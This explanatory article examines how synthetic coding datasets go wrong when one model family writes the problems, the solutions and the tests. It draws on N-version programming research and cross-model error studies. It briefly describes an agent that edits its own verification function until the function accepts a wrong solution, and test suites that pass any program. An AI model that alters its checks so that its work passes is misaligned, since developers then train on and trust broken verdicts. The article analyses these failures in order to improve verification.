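# Correlated errors when one model family writes the problems, answers and tests

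## What it means for a model to write the problem, the answer and the tests

Developers teach language models to program partly with exercises that a computer can mark, called verifiable coding items. Each item has three parts. The statement describes in ordinary language what a program should do. The reference solution is a program that the developer takes as correct; it is usually called the gold patch when the item asks for a change to an existing repository. The test suite is a set of inputs with their expected results. The verifier is whatever determines whether an answer counts as right. For code, this is usually the test suite, and a program passes if it gives the expected result on every input.

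People used to write the problem, the solution and the tests. In many newer datasets, one language model writes all three, or several models from the same family do. Models are in the same family if they share a developer, a base model or most of their training data. The dataset's developer then applies a self-consistency filter, running the solution against the tests and keeping the item if the solution passes. A solution can pass because it and the tests are both right, or because both contain the same mistake.

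### Why developers hand over all three parts

Hard problems with good tests are scarce. For *rStar-Coder* (2025), Microsoft researchers gathered 57,215 problems from programming contests and similar sites, but had only 37,754 left after removing duplicates and problems without a reference solution. The tests for such problems are often few and simple, so a program that is too slow, or wrong on an unusual input, can pass them. The researchers had a language model write 1,565,632 new problems based on the old ones and kept the 380,560 that passed their checks.

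Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *X-Coder* that developers have used the existing collections so heavily that training sets may be contaminated with near-copies of benchmark problems. Their pipeline puts no real problem, solution or test directly into training. OpenAI's o3-mini writes the tasks, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 write candidate solutions, DeepSeek-R1 writes the test inputs, and a majority vote among the solutions determines the expected outputs. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, over 40 points above the model they started from. But when people audited 150 of the fine-tuning tasks, which had already been through all the automatic checks, they found the chosen solution correct in 87.3% of them. The expected outputs were accurate at the same rate.

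That pipeline at least mixes models from three developers. Others use one model for both the solutions and the tests, as KodCode does with GPT-4o, according to *CodeScaler* (2026). In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which produces tasks for agents working in a terminal, one model rewrites the instruction, the solution, the tests and the software environment together, and an item enters training only if its solution earns full reward from its own tests. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent writes a task, a solution and a verification function, and if the solution fails, the agent edits either the solution or the function until they agree. The disagreement may have been the only sign of a mistake, and the agent can remove it as easily by changing the function to accept a wrong answer as by correcting the answer.

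*CrossEnv* (2026) takes the expected outcomes from a run of the reference actions, so a mistake in those actions can become the standard for judging every other attempt. It also requires an agent to succeed in at least two of five fresh attempts. This is decent evidence that the task can be done as checked, but weaker evidence that the check matches the instruction, because an agent with the same habits as the writer may succeed for the same wrong reason. *Olmo 3* (2025) is a milder case. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing problems and wrote solutions to them, but the prompt included the original reference solution wherever the source had one.

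### An item whose parts agree and are wrong

Suppose a problem states a shop's pricing rule as "orders over 100 get 10% off". The model writes a program that discounts every order of 100 or more, and a test that expects a price of 90 for an order of exactly 100. The program returns 90, so the test passes and the filter keeps the item, even though the rule gives no discount on an order of exactly 100. The program and the test contain the same error, and no step in the pipeline checks either against the problem statement.

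A false positive is a wrong program that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct program that the verifier rejects. The discount item produces both, and which errors occur depends entirely on what the suite does at the boundary:

| Test suite | Program that discounts from 100 up (wrong) | Program that discounts only above 100 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 → 50, 200 → 180 | passes: false positive | passes |
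| the same, plus 100 → 90 | passes: false positive | fails: false negative |
| the same, plus 100 → 100 | fails | passes |

The suite with no test at 100 is only weak, but the suite that expects 90 is worse because it rejects solutions that follow the problem statement correctly.

### How a verdict becomes training

The simplest use of a verifier is to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that the developer has selected. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, write the selection as

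$$\mathcal{D} = \{(p, s) : V(s; T) \ge \tau\}$$

where p is a problem, s a candidate solution, T the test suite, V the share of tests that s passes, and τ a threshold that developers typically set to 1, meaning every test. Everything the fine-tuned model sees of the problem's correct answer has come through V. With the discount item, it sees the wrong program as a model answer.

The other use is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier methods scored a model's answers with a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. The model being trained writes its own answers, and the function's result determines the reward. This stage uses the problem statement and the tests, but not the reference solution. Wu and colleagues use their items both ways, pairing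 each problem with its solution for fine-tuning and with its tests for reinforcement learning.

A common algorithm for the second use is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needed a further model, typically of comparable size, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares answers to the same problem with one another. The model writes a group of G answers, answer i earns the reward r_i, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

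$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes eight programs for the discount item with the bad test at 100. Six discount an order of exactly 100 and get a reward of 1, while two correctly discount only orders over 100 and get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each wrong program gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each correct one about −1.73. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages within a group always sum to zero, so if the wrong programs get positive advantages, the correct ones must get negative advantages.

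Now suppose all eight programs make the mistake. Every reward is 1, which equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A sound test at 100 would not help, because all eight programs would fail and every advantage would still be zero. Because such groups waste computation, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua, discards problems on which every answer in the group is right or every answer is wrong, and samples more until the batch is full. A bad test therefore affects training when some of the model's programs make the mistake and others don't. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reviews experiments in which training tolerated random errors in the verdicts better than systematic ones, and a mistake that a whole model family makes is highly systematic.

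### How the parts come to share a mistake

Agreement between solutions is good evidence that they are correct if their errors are independent. The *rStar-Coder* pipeline relies on the idea that wrong solutions tend to diverge while correct ones converge. Errors are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if each program or model failed independently, and then several wrong solutions can converge too. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examines tasks that models consistently failed and finds mishandled boundary cases among the recurring patterns. One would expect different programs to give the same wrong answer in these cases, because there are few ways to get a condition such as "over 100" wrong.

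In the discount item, the cause is a shared misreading of the statement. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how an agent forms one interpretation of the specification and derives both its program and its tests from it, so the tests confirm any misunderstanding. A separate test writer helps only if it doesn't pick up the same interpretation, for instance by reading the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports evidence of this risk from models that wrote formal specifications for faulty programs. Some of the specifications let the faulty program through, more often because they followed the code instead of the written requirement than because they checked too little.

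Even when the problem is read correctly, the program and its tests can both miss the same case, as in the suite that tries only orders of 50 and 200. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a function that expands a range such as "2-5" into a list. The code handled reversed ranges but crashed with an obscure error on "1-2-3" or an empty string instead of reporting a malformed range. They also studied six tasks whose edge cases come from published standards. Tests written from a short description caught 32% of the bugs, even though the prompt asked for edge cases, while tests written from the full list of rules caught all of them. Some of that difference comes from missing information, since the short descriptions left the rules out on purpose, and on well-specified algorithmic problems the full rules made no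 difference. Still, a short description is often the only specification a synthetic item has.

The tests can also have gaps when the program is correct. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services, five times each. All fifteen programs were correct, but the model's tests were weaker. Two of the faults they planted tied a payment key or a place marker in a list to the login session, where the specification tied them to the user. The builder's tests missed these faults in all ten trials, while the same model, working as a verifier in a fresh context, caught them in six. Sion and April found no case in which the code and tests shared a misreading of the specification. They suspect that a strong builder and precise specifications suppressed such cases. That seems plausible, and the problem statements in a synthetic dataset are often less precise than their specifications.

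The answer and the tests can also share a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose the problem statement asks for banker's rounding, which rounds 2.5 to 2, but the model treats the term as meaning that halves round up. It writes a routine that rounds 2.5 to 3 and a test that expects 3. The test passes because its expected value is wrong in the same way, and rereading the statement won't reveal the error. Running the code can expose some of these gaps. If the model had called Python's built-in rounding function, the result would have been 2 and the test would have failed. But running the code can't expose a gap if none of the software it calls has the correct behavior built in.

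*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common each source of error is in wrong tests. Graduate students sorted 100 invalid model-written tests by cause. Of these, 28 expected behaviour that the problem statement never requested, 19 used the wrong function or called a function incorrectly, 15 came from misunderstanding the described logic, 12 from misreading an edge case, and 12 from a statement that was itself ambiguous or incomplete. So misreadings outnumber failures of knowledge, at least in this sample. The count leaves out omissions, since a missing test can't be invalid, and it doesn't measure how often the same model's solution would have made the matching mistake.

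### What gets through and what gets lost

Two harms follow from building a dataset this way. Shared mistakes pass as verified, and sound items end up in the bin.

The loss is easier to overlook, because nobody trains on what the filter removed. Suppose the model gets the discount program right but still writes the bad test. The program returns 100, the test expects 90, and the filter drops the item, although its statement and solution are fine. The filter would have kept the item if the program had made the same mistake as the test. Gureja and colleagues describe the risk as a "closed loop" in which only solutions that the verifier can recognise survive. In their human study, 49% of the programs that had failed model-written tests passed tests written by junior programming experts. The loss matters more for difficult items. Wu and colleagues removed about 36.9% of their tasks because GPT-5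 could not pass a single test on them, reasoning that such tasks were probably ambiguous or underspecified. Some surely were, but GPT-5 could also have failed every test on a clear problem if the expected outputs were wrong.

Model-written verifiers seem to lean towards rejection more generally. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the verifiers on hidden solutions already known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. On the coding tasks, the average acceptance rate for valid solutions was 40.2%. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless lookup out of its list of permitted operations, and its verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The trial solution the model wrote to check its verifier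 left out the same lookup.

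## Choosing the writers: how often models fail together

A developer can try to prevent such shared omissions by having a different model write the tests. Whether that works depends on how often the two models fail on the same inputs. Software engineers asked the same question about human programmers long before language models could write code.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming protects critical systems from software faults. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Some advocates wanted to test software in a similar way, by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that an output is correct if both produce it. This removes the need to work out the right answers, and it relies on the same assumption as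 a self-consistency filter, that faulty programs rarely fail together.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program already tested on several million cases.

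Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

Versions from different universities also failed together, so a common education doesn't explain this well. Some of the shared faults came from gaps in knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson estimated that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation they suggest is that compilers and tests more easily catch the mistakes peculiar to one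 programmer, so the common ones remain. If so, a dataset that has been through many automatic checks could have fewer errors but a higher proportion of shared ones.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development method and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. In the 27 versions from Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the program, had made versions fail on the same input. A NASA-led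 group that included one of the critics later ran the statistical test on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. This account of the dispute comes from one side, but the NASA result makes it hard to attribute the finding to careless students.

Knight and Leveson also warn in their reply that if many programmers are likely to make a certain error, the people who create the test data are likely to make it too. They cite an experiment with eight versions of a program in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the correlated failures.

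Voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, although independent failures would have cut it to about 0.000001. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that reliability varied a lot around these averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### Why separate writers still fail together

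Programs can fail together even if their writers share nothing but the problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why. Imagine every program that people might write for a specification, and pick one at random. Let θ(x) be the chance that it fails on input x. If you pick two programs independently, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Inputs differ in difficulty, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all of them:

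$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² is how often two models would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is added to this. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.5 on 10% of inputs and 0.01 on the other 90%. The average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, and independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.059², or about 0.0035. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.025, which is seven times as high. A failure is evidence that the input is hard, so once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input rises from 5.9% to about 43%.

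Voting does little to reduce these programs' failures. A majority of three fails on half of the hard inputs, just as one program does, so the overall failure rate only drops from 5.9% to 5.0%. With independent failures, it would have dropped to 1.0%. On an input where θ is above 0.5, the majority is wrong more often than a single program. This matters for pipelines such as X-Coder's, where a vote among solutions determines the expected outputs.

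The formula also applies to repeated samples from one language model, with θ(x) as the share of its programs that fail on x. If the model makes the same mistake on an input every time, θ is 1 there and another sample can't expose the mistake. If the model always writes the same program, θ is 0 or 1 on every input, and any two samples fail on the same inputs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Engineers had tried to force such differences, for example by requiring teams to use different programming languages. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a program from method A and a program from method B both fail is

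$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail together less often than independent programs would. Take two writers with the failure rates of the earlier example, each with its own hard 10% of inputs, and vary how far those inputs overlap:

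| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| all | 0.0251 |
| half | 0.0131 |
| one in ten | 0.0035 |
| none | 0.0011 |

Since a tenth of all inputs are hard for B, chance alone would produce an overlap of one in ten, which gives the same result as independence. With no overlap, the result is about three times better. So a second writer is most useful if different inputs are hard for it, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

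Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could estimate θ(x) in practice, because it would take many independently developed programs. Getting many programs is much less of an obstacle with language models, since a developer can sample hundreds for the same problem.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues roughly repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with language models instead of students. They chose 224 contest-style problems, leaving out any too easy or too hard for most models. Their twelve models ranged from small open ones such as Qwen2.5-Coder to DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS 120b and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three prompts. The prompts were a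 plain instruction, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution.

GPT-5-mini, which was not one of the twelve models, generated the test inputs, and human-written reference solutions supplied the expected outputs. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 20 edge cases. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests, since an engineer would never put such programs into a voting system. Of all the programs, 40.2% passed every test, and 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

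To find out whether two programs fail together more than chance predicts, the researchers compare the tests that each one fails. Suppose a problem has T tests, program i fails F_i of them and program j fails F_j. If the failures fell at random, the number of shared failures would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Its mean and variance are

$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_iF_j}{T}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{ij} = \frac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}$$

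If O_ij is the number of tests that both programs actually fail, the score is

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{O_{ij} - E_{ij}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{ij}}}$$

Suppose one program fails four of 20 tests and another fails five. The expected number of shared failures by chance is 4 × 5 / 20 = 1, with a variance of about 0.63. If the second program fails all four tests that the first one fails, Z is (4 − 1) / 0.79, or about 3.8. This much overlap would occur by chance about once in a thousand cases. Because the expected overlap depends on how many tests each program fails, a pair doesn't get a high Z just because both programs fail many tests.

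On ordinary tests the average Z was 2.04, and 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases the average rose to 3.39 and the share to 71.8%. A good part of the increase may be due to the longer suites, because Z grows with the square root of T − 1 for the same degree of correlation, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Dividing Z by √(T − 1) gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is a fairer basis for comparing suites of different lengths.

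The statistical test also assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that when they aren't, even writers with nothing in common would get positive scores. A high Z therefore doesn't prove that two models have the same habits. Comparing pairs on the same problems is more informative, because the difficulty of the tests affects all the pairs. Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on ordinary tests than pairs from different models, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

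Nogueira and colleagues then measured what shared failures cost. They simulated majority votes among three or five programs and compared the improvement with the one that independent failures would have given. They call the ratio redundancy effectiveness:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{average reliability of its members}}{\text{reliability under independence} - \text{average reliability of its members}}$$

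If the members are right on 88% of problems, the vote on 91%, and independent failures would have allowed 95%, the effectiveness is 3/7, or 0.43. In the experiment, average reliability went from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three and 0.44 with five, so adding programs hardly changed it. It depended much more on where the programs came from:

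| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

All twelve models did better in three-way votes with other models than in votes with more samples of themselves. But the choice of partner mattered a lot. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least correlated pair, with an average Z of 0.80, and reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Claude 3.0 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also come from different developers, yet their average Z was 2.40, higher than the average for all pairs. With five programs, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder did worse in a vote than on their own.

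The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs produced 16 different patterns of failure. Most of them had the same underlying fault, which was to rely on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignore the layout. Programs that share a misconception can therefore show low overlap on a test suite, and Knight and Leveson found that unrelated faults can produce overlap. For a filter, it only matters whether the outputs coincide on the inputs it tries. But a developer who wants to repair a dataset needs to know the cause, which Z doesn't identify.

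### Shared wrong answers across developers

A count of joint failures doesn't show whether the two programs give the same wrong answer. This matters because the filter still rejects an item if its solution and expected output are both wrong but different. The best large-scale evidence on matching wrong answers comes from multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models picked the same wrong option.

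Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. They analyzed the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. In a smaller experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. On HELM they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance.

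Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate the possible reasons. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement in error, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where architecture was often unknown, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Agreement in error there was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even after accounting for the developer. *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025), which Kim and colleagues cite as concurrent work, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

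It is not settled why this happens. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may be converging, and cite work that found similar internal representations in different networks. Selection could also contribute, because the questions that two accurate models both get wrong probably include an unusually high share with tempting wrong options or mistaken answer keys. I would expect even models with little in common to choose the same answer on those questions.

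Nogueira and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite, that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways. Both results can be true, because Kim and colleagues measured how often wrong answers match, while Nogueira and colleagues measured how often failures fall on the same tests. Stronger models might avoid the simple errors that weaker models share and still give the same wrong answers to the few hard questions they misread. Testing this would require a study of how often wrong outputs match in code.

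There are other reasons for caution about applying the multiple-choice figures to code. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, while a program can usually go wrong in many ways, so accidental matches should be rarer in code. Boundary errors such as the one in the discount item are an exception. The models behind the figures are also old.

Some newer evidence supports this. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. The models' general preferences for certain options would have produced about five matches. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched on ten of the 15 questions they both missed, also about twice the expected number. With the largest model, Claude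 Opus 4.7, GPT-4.1 matched on six of 12, which was not statistically significant. The errors were confident, in that each model usually repeated its wrong answer when Ding sampled it again. The sample is very small and a few of the answer keys may be wrong, but the results show that models from rival companies can confidently make the same mistake.

### When another family helps less than expected

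A second model from another family may be less correlated with the first and still let through as many shared errors, if it is less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work this out for two models that judge whether claims are true. A false agreement is a false claim that both accept. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

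$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose that two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both accept to 8.2%. But if the new model's error rate is 26%, that share is back at 9.8%. The less accurate model will also disagree with more correct answers, so a filter will throw out more sound items.

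Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This was partly because two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the accuracy gap, but the benefit was still at most about one percentage point, and it disappeared among models of similar size. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

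That range is the most useful figure for choosing writers. Same-family and cross-family pairs differ only slightly on average in how often they fail together, but the differences between particular pairs are many times larger.

### The same model, a sibling or another family

Sampling the same model again mainly removes errors that it makes only some of the time. This is easy and worth doing, but the low effectiveness that Nogueira and colleagues measured suggests that most of the remaining errors recur. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times, at least 80% of its answers were the same in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in nearly half of those cases. Nogueira and colleagues' results also suggest that rewording the prompt doesn't help much with code. Keeping the solution out of the test writer's context stops it from copying the solution's errors, but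 doesn't stop the model from making them again.

Another model from the same family can help if it is stronger or has different training for code, but it is a poor choice if the aim is independence. In Kim and colleagues' data, two of Meta's Llama models, a language model and a related vision model, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, votes between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, both from OpenAI, were right on 97% of problems. This was the best result of any pair, but GPT-OSS alone was right on 98%.

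A capable model from another family is the best default of the three. For code, it recovered close to half of the improvement that independence would allow, while using the same model again recovered about a quarter. A different developer doesn't guarantee independent errors, though. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Models can share training data, or one can be trained on another's outputs, without anyone disclosing it. If the only available model from another family is much weaker, a developer may do better with two samples from the strong model and some other source of evidence.

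### Measuring shared errors on one's own data

A developer can settle much of this with a pilot. The pilot mainly needs problems that resemble the intended dataset and have answers that don't come from any candidate model. The human-written reference solutions that Nogueira and colleagues used are a good example to follow. If one of the candidates supplies the expected outputs, its mistakes will count as correct and the other models will appear to fail.

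Each candidate should write several solutions to every problem, and the developer should save the actual outputs as well as whether they were right. For each pair, including a model paired with itself, three quantities are worth calculating:

- the share of tests that both programs fail;
- the share of those joint failures in which the outputs are identical;
- Z, or the correlation obtained by dividing it by √(T − 1).

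Multiplying the first two gives the rate of identical wrong outputs, which is the closest of these measures to what a filter would let through. Z helps explain that rate by separating a tendency to fail together from a tendency to fail often. If a model will write the dataset's tests too, the pilot should also have each candidate write expected outputs for a fixed set of inputs, because a model may make different errors when it predicts an output than when it writes a program.

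The pilot needs to be fairly large. If two models give identical wrong outputs on four problems out of 200, the estimated rate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%. Running thousands of tests on those 200 problems wouldn't narrow the interval much, because one misreading can cause many tests to fail. The interval should therefore be calculated by resampling whole problems. The rate for edge cases should be calculated separately, because averages over ordinary inputs can hide mistakes the models share.

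Without trusted answers, a developer can still find a minimum rate at which two models make the same error. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, and ask about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check shows a shared error rate of at least 6% and misses the shared errors in the other four pairs.

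For the discount item, the claims could be "an order of exactly 100 gets the discount" and "an order of exactly 100 does not get the discount". Two confused models might accept both, and the check would catch the contradiction. But if both models misread "over 100" as "100 or more", they would accept the first claim and reject the second. Their answers would be consistent, so the check would miss the error.

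## Accepting an item because the model's answers and tests agree

A self-consistency filter can miss errors that the solution and the tests share. How often this happens depends partly on where the expected outputs come from.

### Expected outputs written directly

In the simplest design, the model that writes the solution also writes the test inputs and expected outputs. KodCode is an example, according to *rStar-Coder*. KodCode's developers produced 447,000 prompts from 12 sources, mainly for single functions that need few tests.

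The method works badly on contest problems, because the model has to predict the result of a long computation without running any code. *rStar-Coder* tested it on 64 human-written problems with reference solutions and 3,150 test inputs. Only 12.7% of the outputs that GPT-4o wrote were right, while a vote among programs written by QwQ-32B gave the right output 96.8% of the time. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that solves about twice as many LiveCodeBench problems as GPT-4o, so voting doesn't account for the whole difference. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also reports that most test cases that models write without running code are incorrect.

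The filter removes many of these wrong outputs. An arithmetic error rarely gives the same value that a program returns, so the solution fails and the filter drops the item. A misreading of the problem is more dangerous because it can lead the solution and the program to the same wrong value.

### A vote among solutions

Running code avoids the slips in arithmetic. A model supplies only the test inputs, the pipeline runs several solutions on them, and the most common output becomes the expected one. If A_j(x) is the output of solution j on input x, the expected output is

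$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[A_j(x) = y]$$

where m is the number of solutions and the sum counts how many of them return y.

In the *rStar-Coder* pipeline, GPT-4o writes two functions for each problem. One generates inputs of adjustable size, and the other checks that they obey the problem's limits. QwQ-32B then writes 16 solutions, which run on at least 50 inputs. Solutions agree only if their outputs match on every input. The pipeline keeps a problem only if at least 60% of its solutions, or ten of the 16, agree. For problems derived from the harder Codeforces contest problems, the threshold falls to 40%, or seven solutions. The lower threshold keeps difficult problems that the filter would otherwise discard, but it applies where a shared mistake is probably most likely.

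Wu and colleagues choose the expected output for each input by a separate vote among the solutions, so different groups of solutions can determine different outputs. They then choose a reference solution by scoring each candidate on how well it matches the voted outputs on half of the tests. Tests with large input files count up to four times as much as those with small ones. The winner must also do best, or nearly best, on the other half. This protects against a candidate that won by luck, but not against a mistake that most of the solutions share, because the expected outputs in both halves come from the same solutions' votes.

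Wu and colleagues tested the vote on 500 problems with trusted outputs from TACO, a collection of contest problems. Voting among eight DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the right output for 94.7% of the inputs. The share of 20-test suites with every output right is probably much higher than the one-third expected if errors were independent, because errors tend to cluster in particular problems. The reference solution that the procedure selected failed at least one trusted test on 15.0% of the problems.

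Sampling more solutions from DeepSeek-R1 barely raised accuracy, which was 94.4% with four solutions, 94.7% with eight and 95.1% with sixteen. On problems from the site CodeChef it stayed at 92.8%, as one would expect if the model kept making the same mistakes. Adding a second model helped more. In another comparison on 500 TACO problems, four DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave 89.9% accuracy, while two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3 gave 92.6%, with about a quarter fewer errors. Four solutions from each model gave 92.9%. It isn't clear why four DeepSeek-R1 solutions did so much worse here than in the first experiment, so only comparisons within each experiment are safe.

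These measurements may overstate how well the method works. TACO's problems are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the problem statements were written for human contestants. The audit of 150 synthetic tasks, which found wrong expected outputs in 12.7%, is closer to how the method is actually used. In 94% of the bad cases, the task specified a function but no way of reading input or printing a result, and the expected outputs were empty. Voting failed to catch these errors, presumably because the candidate programs all defined the function and printed nothing, so their outputs agreed.

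Wu and colleagues added a rule that rejects such tasks. About one of the 150 audited tasks would pass this rule despite having wrong expected outputs. However, the auditors may have missed subtler mistakes. A difficulty classifier gave 90% of a sample of the generated tasks a Codeforces-style rating of 2400 or 2600, and few people could reliably check an answer at that level.

### Solutions and tests scored against each other

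A vote treats every solution equally, but another design uses the solutions and tests to rank each other. *EVOSYN* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) has DeepSeek-V3 write new programming problems, with 16 solutions and 16 test suites for each, and runs every solution against every suite. Its initial rule favoured solutions that passed many suites and suites that many solutions passed. This rule is flawed because a suite that accepts every program gets the top score.

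They therefore had the model propose better rules over 20 rounds. The best one gives each solution s a quality q(s), the share of suites that it passes, and scores each suite t by how well it separates good solutions from bad ones:

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \mathrm{mean}\{q(s) : s \text{ passes } t\} - \mathrm{mean}\{q(s) : s \text{ fails } t\}$$

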